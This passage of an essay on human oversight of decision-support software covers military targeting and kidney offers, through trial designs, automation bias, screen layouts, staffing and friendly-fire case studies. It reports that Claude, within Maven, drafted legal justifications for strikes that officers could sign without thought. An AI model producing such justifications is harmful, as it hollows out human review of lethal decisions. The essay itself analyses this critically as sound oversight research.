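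Reviewers may behave differently after months with a system. Some learn where it fails. Others stop checking it, or start ignoring all its alarms because so many are false. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials had addressed such changes.

The proposed trial would measure four effects. The invented figures below show how accurate four groups of reviewers might be in its fourth month.

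| Group | Correct decisions in month four |
|---|---|
| Has never had the software | 80% |
| Gets the software for the first time this month | 88% |
| Has had the software since month one | 83% |
| Had the software until this month, and has just lost it | 76% |

The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who have never had the software, and here it is a gain of eight points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, and is a loss of five points. Together they make up the global effect, which compares long-term users with people who have never had it:

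global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 8 − 5 = 3 points

The skilling effect is the difference in performance between people who have just lost the software and people who never had it. Here, those who lost it do four points worse, which would mean that using the software had made them worse at deciding without it. An organisation whose system might fail or be switched off by an enemy has good reason to measure this effect.

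A short experiment would measure only the immediate gain of eight points. Many trials instead randomize, for each case, whether the reviewer gets the software's help. This design can also mislead, because experience with the software affects how the reviewer performs without it. If partial use had the same effects as full use in this example, such a trial would compare 83% with 76% and show a gain of seven points, when the true gain from adopting the software is three.

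Wang and Baiocchi's alternative is a "stepped double wedge" design. It randomly assigns reviewers to have the software throughout, never have it, start using it partway through, or start with it and later lose it. The starting and stopping dates are staggered so that each month contains all the groups needed for the comparisons. A five-month trial has ten schedules and so needs at least ten reviewers, though so few would give very imprecise results. A trial that measures only the global effect needs fewer reviewers if it gives half of them the software and compares them with the rest.

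The design assumes that reviewers do not affect one another and that the software stays the same. Both assumptions would be doubtful in a targeting cell, where analysts talk to each other and the supplier may replace a model, as happened with Maven. Assigning whole teams to each schedule would help with the first problem but require many teams.

A national transplant network is better placed to run such a trial. The United States has more than 250 transplant centres, which could start using a new tool in different, randomly assigned months. The kidney prediction tool instead went from a pilot at 15 programmes to a national launch in January 2023. A staggered start could have shown how surgeons' use of it changed with experience.

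If the benefit of the software fades, the four effects do not show whether reviewers are following more of its errors or ignoring more of its good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the reviewers. Including some cases with known answers would also help distinguish the two explanations. Reviewers who have become too trusting will follow wrong advice more often, and may need a different display or more time to check. Those who have stopped listening will reject right advice more often, and may need fewer false alarms.

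### Whether refusing good advice is the larger problem

Kahn and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion deserves more attention than it gets. International statements on military AI focus on automation bias, and psychologists have found that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for harm caused by action. Refusing good advice can therefore do a lot of damage but draw little criticism. Their main evidence is the 45% figure, which probably doesn't measure aversion. Their historical example is the USS Vincennes, but accounts differ on whether the ship's system identified the airliner correctly.

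A better argument for their view is that a good machine is right far more often than wrong, so reviewers have many more chances to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice. If a machine makes 950 right recommendations and 50 wrong ones, a reviewer who refuses 10% of the right ones and follows half of the wrong ones makes 95 wrongful refusals and only 25 commission errors. If we only counted mistakes, aversion would look like the larger problem by almost four to one.

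However, one kind of mistake can do far more harm than the other. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on automation bias, note that overreliance has harmed bystanders as well as users, and that some cases were fatal. In the example, the 25 commission errors do more total harm than the 95 refusals if each does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a refusal. That is very likely when a commission error means killing a family and a refusal means striking a day later. It is much less likely for kidney offers, because a patient whose surgeon refuses a good kidney may die before another arrives.

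Rejecting the machine's advice is not always the cautious choice. If software identifies an aircraft as friendly, an officer who rejects that advice may fire and kill the people aboard. A test for targeting should therefore report responses to advice to strike separately from responses to advice to hold fire, including how often reviewers follow each kind when it is wrong. The published results from West Point combine cases where the advice wrongly identified an aircraft as an enemy with cases where it wrongly identified one as friendly, although the first error could lead a crew to shoot down its own side and the second could let an attacker through.

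## How to present a recommendation to the person reviewing it

When tests show that reviewers follow too much wrong advice or reject too much right advice, one remedy is to change what the screen shows and in what order. But several popular changes only make people more or less willing to follow the machine, whether it is right or wrong.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Recording an answer first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which slow people down so that they think a case through. These functions come from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), and include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out". In the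 experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations did. However, participants often found the most effective versions frustrating, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited disproportionately.

A later trial gives less support for judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first and could then revise scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the advice. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points.

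The software alone scored at least as well as either group, so anchoring on it usually helped. Among doctors who answered before seeing its advice, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the advice and fell in 12. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how doctors would cope with software that was often wrong.

The software also anchored on the doctors' answers, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering them. Its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases where it had the doctor's answers, compared with 3% where it did not. A language model used this way should therefore produce its answer before it receives the reviewer's. A fixed formula such as the KDPI doesn't have this problem.

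### Showing confidence

A confidence figure can help a reviewer judge how much weight to give their own doubt. Suppose software classifies a building as military with 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1. An analyst who is right about such buildings 80% of the time thinks it is civilian. That judgment divides the odds by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), leaving 4.75 to 1, or an 83% chance that the building is military. If the software were 60% confident, the same doubt would lower the chance to 27%. The calculation assumes that the confidence figures are accurate and that the analyst and the software make independent mistakes.

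*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with advice from a model. The researchers tried highlighting the parts of the advice that the model was unsure about, adding a permanent disclaimer, and implying the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the advice. In some versions, people who had just misjudged whether to rely on it became more confident.

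Talbert proposes showing the recommendation first and the confidence figure only after the analyst has recorded a judgment. This stops the figure from swaying the analyst, but the recommendation still can, so it would be safer to withhold both until then. The screen also needs to show what the confidence figure refers to. Software can correctly assign 99% confidence that a photograph shows a naval base, but if the photograph is seven years old, the base may no longer be there.

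### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Software can produce a fluent reason for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one. A reviewer who cannot check the reason can judge only whether it sounds plausible, which often won't show whether the recommendation is right.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode incorrect advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. People seem to have become somewhat more willing to accept advice in general, with no sign that they got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

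That may still be useful in some settings. If a machine makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones, these figures mean that people accept about 42 more of the right ones and about two more of the wrong ones. The second number is uncertain, and the data would fit anything from about four fewer to eight or nine more. The tradeoff might be acceptable for kidney offers, where refusing a good kidney is the more likely mistake. If the figures are right, it would do more harm than good in targeting if a wrong strike did more than about 18 times as much harm as a missed target.

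More detail can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In the same experiment, people were less likely to override wrong advice when they received separate advice for each kind of data instead of one combined recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Vered and others in which explanations sometimes made people accept more wrong suggestions.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify the answer. An explanation is useful when checking it is much quicker than solving the problem from scratch and would reveal a wrong answer. "Features consistent with military use" fails this test, but "Watchtowers beside this building", with an arrow on a recent dated image, passes because an analyst looking at Minab could have seen within seconds that the towers had gone. For a kidney,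 a rise in creatinine with a link to the laboratory results is more useful than "poor function".

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Source citations, and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations, were associated with less overreliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* made explanations easier to verify by rewriting them to include relevant outside information, without retraining the model.

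### Contrary evidence and the age of the data

Designers can also put the case against a recommendation on the screen. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend showing "defeaters", which are signals that a recommendation may be flawed. An undercutting defeater, such as the age of a photograph, gives a reason to distrust the data. A rebutting defeater, such as a photograph of children in the yard, supports a different answer. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias.

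The Minab strike somewhat supports that preference, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings showing only that the data was old. A picture of a play area would probably have been harder to dismiss. But somebody has to find such a picture, while software can display the data's date for every target, so a good screen needs both.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters would overload reviewers, who might then ignore them all. People may also follow warnings that are wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care doctors difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One group saw a list of treatments to avoid. When the list was poor, these doctors chose treatments on it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided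 doctors, even though some of those treatments were good. Showing reviewers the contrary evidence, which they can examine, is therefore safer than only telling them what to avoid.

### A written reason

Talbert would require the person authorising a strike to write one sentence explaining why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If they cannot, the authorisation pauses. Having to write the sentence is meant to make people look at the evidence more carefully.

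The experimental support is indirect. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Skitka's team in which people made fewer commission and omission errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Expecting to answer only for a separate tracking task did not help. A written reason should therefore address whether the recommendation is right. A box confirming that the reviewer followed procedure would probably achieve little.

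The sentence giving the reviewer's reason can easily become a formality. Air Force Times reports that Claude, when it was part of Maven, automatically drafted legal justifications for strikes. An officer can sign such a draft without having to think of a reason. A simple check is whether the same sentence would fit every other target on the list.

Any requirement to explain a decision in writing should apply equally to approvals and refusals. Talbert warns that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, people will approve by default. With kidney offers, the easy choice is often to decline, so a sentence explaining why this patient is better off waiting is more useful than one justifying acceptance.

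### A second reader who has not seen the first answer

Two readers catch more errors than one only if they do not make all the same mistakes. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two readers each miss 20% of bad recommendations, as in the example of analysts and software checking old targets, the share that both miss is 4% if their mistakes are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1. A second reader who sees the first one's answer is likely to anchor on it, which raises the correlation. Adding a second reader also leads to more wrongful refusals. If each reader independently rejects 5% of sound recommendations and either can stop the action, together they stop almost 10%.

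Talbert wants the people who authorise a strike to be different from those who find the target, and says US practice already reflects this. But their judgments are not independent if the commander sees the analyst's conclusion. For an independent judgment, a second analyst would need to see the evidence without the first analyst's conclusion.

Surgeons usually know when other hospitals have refused a kidney. Stewart, Lindemans and colleagues (2018), in *DonorNet and Biases in Decision-Making*, sent the same 20 hypothetical offers to 68 doctors, but hid the other refusals and the patient's place on the list from some of them. Those doctors accepted 63.5% of offers, and the rest accepted 61.5%. The experiment was too small to show whether hiding the refusals makes a difference.

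In the experiment, individual doctors accepted anywhere from 11% to 95% of the offers, so much depends on who is on call. Acceptance varied about ten times as much among doctors at the same centre as between centres. A colleague at the same hospital can therefore give a different opinion, though the experiment doesn't show whose was right. *Enhancing Kidney Allograft Decision Making* (Mansy, Case and colleagues) found that doctors at one centre accepted about 27% more simulated offers after an intense discussion of their criteria, but nobody knows whether the extra kidneys would have been worth accepting.

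The rule for disagreements should depend on which mistake is worse. An objection from either reader should put a strike on hold. For a kidney, it may make more sense to ask a second surgeon only if the first refuses, and to accept the kidney if the second would.

### Options that never reach the screen

All these measures improve the review of what is on the screen, but they don't address the options that software has already filtered out. Talbert, writing in the military journal War on the Rocks, considers this filtering the deeper problem. Greater scepticism might have helped the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, because they had trusted the system's classification over contrary information available to them. For options that never appear, Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, other targets or its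 uncertainty, even if this takes longer. Missile defence, where seconds matter, could be an exception.

The logic is sound for a reviewer who has only the screen:

share of errors caught = share that the screen makes visible × share of those that the reviewer catches

If the screen leaves out what would reveal 30% of the errors, a perfect reviewer who sees only the screen catches 70%. But reviewers can sometimes see more than the screen shows. In Talbert's own training exercise, an analyst found the missing person by rewinding footage that the software had given low priority. Careful reviewers can make up for some omissions if they have access to the unfiltered material and time to search it.

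The harm from an omission depends on what is missing. The commander loses an opportunity if the software hides a better target, but people may die if a civilian site is missing. On 3 October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which the crew had mistaken for an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off more than an hour early and the list was not in its systems, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016).

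This kind of failure is older than the software Talbert worries about, because AI played no part in hiding the hospital. CENTCOM (2016) also blamed fatigue, human error and equipment failures, and the no-strike list alone might not have prevented the attack. CENTCOM's remedy was still the kind Talbert recommends, since aircraft systems now carry the list before take-off.

Showing more options may not help if they all come from the same model. In the sepsis experiment, doctors who saw one recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those who saw two or three options and 47.1% for unaided doctors. The differences could be due to chance, but they don't support showing longer lists. Always following the single recommendation would have led to an optimal choice in only 31.8% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues found that doctors often improved on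 a poor recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Doctors with several options tended to pick one from the list, whether or not the list was good.

A commander cannot adjust a strike on the wrong building in this way, but the result still supports getting alternatives from a separate source, such as an analyst who has not seen the software's ranking.

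In kidney allocation, transplant programmes use filters to skip kidneys they would not accept, so a surgeon may not see an offer for a patient who is on the match run. OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Offer Filters* describes a change that turns filters on by default, based on each programme's past acceptances, though programmes can alter or remove them. In the six months after the change took effect in November 2024, filters removed 26.8% of offers, up from 17.6%, according to OPTN (2025). The median time between the first and last notification about a kidney fell from 1.57 hours to 1.17.

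This faster search is a benefit. Toll, McGehee and colleagues, in *Kidney Programs Can Filter Off a Majority of Their Unwanted Organ Offers*, report that an earlier pilot did not reduce the number of transplants, even though some centres received over 75% fewer offers. That is good evidence that filters do not prevent many transplants. However, the total could hold steady even if filters harmed a few patients for whom an unusual kidney would have been worth accepting.

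A filter can also be based on little evidence. In the pilot described in *Getting to Yes Faster*, the software could propose a filter if a centre had accepted no offers of a certain type from at least 20 donors. A centre that would accept one in ten such kidneys has a 12% chance of accepting none from 20 donors (0.9²⁰). Once the filter is on, the centre cannot accept these kidneys, so it cannot discover the mistake from its own record.

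As a good safeguard, the pilot's 29 centres continued to receive every offer for several months while the researchers counted the accepted offers that the filters would have hidden. A programme could keep checking the filters by letting through a random sample of the offers they would hide. The programme can also exempt a patient from all filters, but OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Kidney Offer Filters* sets that option to "No" by default.

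Patients cannot easily tell when their offers are being filtered. A Medicare payment scheme that is compulsory for selected hospitals requires them to tell Medicare patients within ten days of the patients becoming ineligible for offers, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update*. But a patient whose offers are filtered remains eligible, so filtering does not trigger this notice. The scheme has also dropped its requirement for hospitals to review declined offers with patients, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

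### A screen for a target

Nobody has tested either of the following screens as a whole. Each item takes time to read, so an organisation should try each screen on cases with known errors and remove any items that don't help. The target screen is for a planned strike on a building, where reviewers have time to look. It begins with two images because, as Albergotti notes, reviewers of the Minab target had little reason to doubt it unless they compared current images with older ones.

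| Step | What the reviewer sees | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The newest image beside an older one, both dated, with no label or recommendation. The reviewer records what the building appears to be. | The building's use has changed, or the newest image is too old |
| 2 | A map of nearby schools, hospitals and no-strike sites from several sources, with the time each list was loaded | A civilian site is missing from one source, or a list failed to load |
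| 3 | The database label, the date someone last compared it with an image, and analysts' unresolved notes | The label is out of date, or a doubt never reached the planners |
| 4 | The recommendation, with two or three facts linked to dated sources | The evidence does not support the conclusion |
| 5 | The strongest evidence against the recommendation | The software has misclassified the site |
| 6 | The software's confidence, and its error rate on similar sites | The reviewer has misjudged a familiar type of site, or the software is unreliable on this type |
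| 7 | An analyst's alternatives, including waiting, and a sample of what the software filtered out | The ranking has hidden a better option |
| 8 | Equally easy ways to approve, hold or refuse, and a box for a one-sentence reason | The reviewer has no reason specific to this target |

A second analyst completes steps 1 and 2 without seeing the first analyst's answer, and an objection from either puts the target on hold.

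### A screen for a kidney offer

The kidney screen mainly has to guard against needless refusals. According to UNOS, the existing US tool predicts the wait for another offer and the patient's survival over three years without a transplant. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* describes software that also predicts the quality of the next kidney. McCulloh and colleagues found that professionals agreed more, and felt more confident, when a screen presented the risk of death as a loss instead of a gain. It isn't clear which framing leads to better decisions, so the kidney screen shows both.

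| Step | What the surgeon sees | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The donor's history, test results, biopsy and photographs, each with its time, beside the patient's condition. The surgeon records a provisional answer. | A result is missing or out of date |
| 2 | The KDPI and the donor facts that raise it most | The surgeon has given one fact too much weight, or the score omits damage seen in step 1 |
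| 3 | The predicted wait for another offer, and the likely quality of that kidney | The surgeon is waiting for a better kidney that is unlikely to come |
| 4 | The patient's chances of surviving and of dying over three years without a transplant | The surgeon has underestimated the risk of waiting |
| 5 | Specific defects that other hospitals found, without the number of refusals | The donor's record omits a defect, or the surgeon would have copied other refusals |
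| 6 | A sample of recent offers that filters removed for this patient | A filter no longer suits the patient |
| 7 | Equally easy ways to accept or decline, and a box for a one-sentence reason. A refusal goes to a second surgeon, who first sees only step 1. | The first surgeon is unusually strict |

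## Time, training and authority to refuse

The target screen has eight steps, and an analyst could easily spend an hour or more working through them for one building. Whether analysts have that much time depends on the number of targets and how many people are available to check them.

### How many analysts a day's targets need

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and, by the White House count that Klare reports, about 340 a day over the first 38 days. The staff needed to check a day's targets is:

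analysts = targets × hours per target ÷ hours in a shift

If each target takes two hours and a shift lasts eight, vetting would take 250 analysts on the first day and 85 on an average day. A second, independent check of every target would double both numbers. The two-hour figure is an assumption, but it is within the range the Washington Post reported for vetting in Gaza.

An armed force planning a war could find 250 people among Maven's tens of thousands of users, but few of those users can vet a target. Shanahan's complaint about unfilled targeting posts suggests that trained analysts are in short supply. A team of 20, the size of the Army group that used Maven to match a far larger targeting cell, would have less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets and 28 minutes for each of 340. Commanders also need time to approve the strikes. At ten minutes per approval, 1,000 targets would keep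 21 commanders busy for a full shift.

Analysts can do much of this work before a war. The White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets, which can be vetted early because factories rarely move. At two hours each, 25 analysts could vet 1,000 such sites in ten working days. But if 1% of sites change use each year, about 49 of the 1,000 entries will be wrong after five years. Comparing each site with a new image shortly before the strike might take 15 minutes. For all 1,000 sites, that is 250 hours, or one shift for 32 people, an eighth of the time the original vetting took. Nothing published suggests that anyone made this comparison for the school in Minab.

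Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Stanley also reported a reduction "from weeks to hours" in the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region. The two figures probably describe different steps, and neither shows how long anyone spent examining the evidence. When software finds the right image in seconds, commanders can use the analyst time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

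### Organ offers at night

A surgeon usually has longer than ten minutes to consider an organ but cannot choose when the offer comes. British liver surgeons have 45 minutes to answer an offer, and US surgeons typically answered kidney offers within an hour in the records that Stubblefield studied. A US hospital that accepts 100 kidneys a year and declines 105 offers for each, the average number, would handle about 10,600 offers a year, or 29 a day. If they arrived evenly around the clock, almost ten would come between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Some would be for the same kidney, offered to several of the hospital's patients, so the surgeon might have fewer decisions to make. Filters that remove 26.8% of offers, as the US filters did in late 2024 and early 2025, would leave about seven a night.

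Commanders often set their own deadlines for fixed targets, but a donated kidney deteriorates whatever the hospital does. A surgeon and a patient near the top of the list can still agree in advance, during the day, which risks are worth taking, so that the surgeon on call only has to judge whether a particular kidney fits what they agreed. The second surgeon who reviews refusals should also be rested.

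### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Extra staff and daytime preparation help less when a missile may be about to hit. The US Army's Patriot system detects and can shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

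The first shooting happened shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, as a Royal Air Force Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on a Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent the aircraft a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew received no reply and fired.

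The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so broadly that the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

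Talbert's view that the Patriot crews disregarded contrary information does not fit the Tornado case well, because this crew had very little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their IFF equipment lacked one of the code sets that coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. Their training probably made them too ready to believe the symbol, but a more sceptical crew would have had little to check it against and could only have waited, at the risk of being hit if the missile was real.

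The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two mistaken shootings amount to one in about 20,000 flights. Even at that low rate, two of the 11 targets engaged, or 18%, were friendly, which is the base-rate trap again, with friendly aircraft in place of civilians.

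The same ratio makes a missing IFF reply weak evidence of an enemy. With roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, an IFF failure rate of 1% would mean that about 40 friendly flights failed to reply for every missile. The board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". That would suit a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be deadly, but it was a poor match for conditions when many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended more control by the operators, with new software, displays and training to support it. However, adding a confirmation step would not have helped the crews in some of the incidents, because the system was already in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken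 target (Kahn and colleagues, 2024).

When people have only a minute to decide, most of the useful judgment has to come earlier. Planners can narrow the criteria to the weapons an enemy has and route returning aircraft away from the batteries. The board recommended safe return corridors, and the British inquiry thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the flight procedures had considered where the batteries were.

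### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot. With either system, the crew can identify aircraft themselves, or the system can identify them or pick out threats for a person to engage. In its most automatic mode, either can fire unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy nevertheless taught their crews to use the systems very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On a Navy ship, several sailors work to identify an aircraft, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

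A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many air units as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But it told them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. A Navy crew who followed that rule in Kuwait might well have shot down the Tornado too.

In the best-known Aegis disaster, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. Crootof cites it as a case of trusting the machine, because the ship's display showed the airliner with a fighter's icon. Kahn and colleagues write instead that Aegis worked correctly and that the crew failed to recognise what it showed.

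The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports Kahn and colleagues on the main point. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending, and one reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. If a display showed a fighter, it was probably repeating the crew's own identification.

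The Vincennes shooting is not a clear case of algorithm aversion, because people can reject information only after they have taken it in. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, the year before. A false report of a descending fighter fitted the attack the crew were expecting. Teaching them to trust Aegis more would have helped only if it had also led somebody to read the altitude on the display.

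### The Gettysburg, 36 years later

In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew of two ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. Somebody had mistaken an American aircraft for an anti-ship missile of the kind that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing for months.

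*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found people believed the IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft were working, although both had been unreliable for weeks. Observers on the Gettysburg also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and nobody corrected it. This looks like an omission error, since the crew treated the lack of a friendly signal as informative although the equipment that should have supplied it was unreliable.

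Poor preparation made such a mistake more likely. The Gettysburg and its aircraft carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea. One official would have liked the group to sail together for more than two days, so that people could find out what did not work and try something else.

The table compares the three mistakes for which an official inquiry describes the crew's view in some detail. The last column is a judgment made with hindsight.

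| Shooting | What the system indicated | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, which was correct | A second person comparing the spoken reports with the display before the captain fired |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile, which was wrong | Criteria based on Iraqi weapons, and a link to the wider air picture |
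| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two "unknown" aircraft, which left out what mattered | A prominent warning that IFF was unreliable, and a call to the carrier to ask who was still flying |

### Why people do not refuse

The Navy partly attributes the Gettysburg shooting to a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. The investigation found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the team in the command centre could not help the captain regain awareness of it. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed before the officer on watch for the carrier group gave an order to hold fire.

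The captain had also called superiors to voice concern when commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence that evening. The reassignment added to the confusion in the air. An officer who can object to a plan but cannot stop it lacks the authority that meaningful review requires.

Refusing can also be bad for a career, even when it is right. Assume, as before, that a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target. An officer who considered only those harms would refuse any target with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the officer's superiors notice every refusal but discover only one wrong strike in 50. If blame is proportional to harm, the expected blame for a wrong strike is only about twice the blame for a missed target (99 ÷ 50). An officer trying to avoid blame would then refuse only if the chance of error was above about 34%.

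Those numbers are invented, but superiors do press the people who supply targets. B., the Israeli officer, described superiors shouting for more targets, and Pentagon leaders pressed for more before the war with Iran. Analysts in such a system will hear about a missed target the same day but may never hear about a family killed by mistake.

In transplantation, fear of blame mostly discourages surgeons from accepting organs. Public statistics for US transplant centres include the share of patients who are alive with a working kidney a year after the operation. A failed transplant lowers that figure, but it is unaffected when a patient dies after the surgeon refused a good kidney for them. At a small centre that does 50 transplants a year and expects two or three to fail, two more failures would almost double the failure rate.

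Suppose accepting a bad kidney does as much harm as refusing a good one. The surgeon should then accept any kidney that is more likely to be good than bad. But if hospitals notice every bad acceptance and only one in ten harmful refusals, a surgeon who wants to avoid blame will accept only when the chance of a bad kidney is below about 9%. The official statistics adjust for donor and patient risk, which should make surgeons less cautious. But the adjustment cannot include damage that the surgeon can see and the registry does not record, so surgeons may still refuse some kidneys needlessly for fear of a bad result.

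The offer acceptance measures that US regulators approved in 2021 penalize refusals as well. That is a sensible correction, but it could push a surgeon to accept a kidney that really is bad. Neither statistic shows whether a particular decision was right.

An armed force can make refusal easier by allowing only a named superior to lift an analyst's hold and requiring that superior to record a reason. The superior then becomes answerable for going ahead, and the analyst does not have to persuade a higher-ranking officer. Refusal is also easier when the people who rate the analysts' performance are not the ones who need the targets. A quota for refusals would be a mistake, because an analyst could meet it by refusing at random.

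### Can training keep up with the tempo?

There is some evidence that training changes how people use a machine. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians did, though they were also better at the task. The Patriot crew largely did what the Army had trained them to do. If training can teach people to engage early and trust the system, it can presumably also teach them when to wait.

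In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that armed forces should train practical judgment, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule covers it. In one of their examples, security software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The user looks at the video, sees no weapon and prevents any harm. The user needs to know something about what the software can do, but not how it reached its answer. Wood and Rebera also point out that software can correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss a moral reason not to attack.

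Wood and Rebera maintain that nobody can reduce this kind of judgment to rules, because if it could be reduced, programmers would probably have put the rules into the software already. That is a weak argument about what machines can't do, since learned models already recognise faces and objects without anyone having written the rules. The case for training still holds, because a reviewer who notices different things from the machine is useful even if a later machine could notice them too. It is harder to know whether the training has worked, because they say that many of the qualities they want to develop cannot be quantified. An armed force could at least count how many planted errors its analysts catch before and after a course.

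They also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, which would mean that a high tempo uses it up. Critics made a related argument on 16 September 2026 at a congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included Feldstein, the former US official, and Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Earlier in the war, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, had warned in comments to a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality".

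The military and its critics largely agree about the speed. Stanley presented it to Congress as an achievement and said the remaining question was how to extend the technology to more than three million users. US officials also argue, according to Klare, that rapid strikes stop Iran from rebuilding its forces. This argument is serious because a missile launcher left alone for a day may fire, but speed is usually worth much less against fixed buildings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which is critical of AI in weapons, accepts that the case for it is serious and that no human team can process information as fast.

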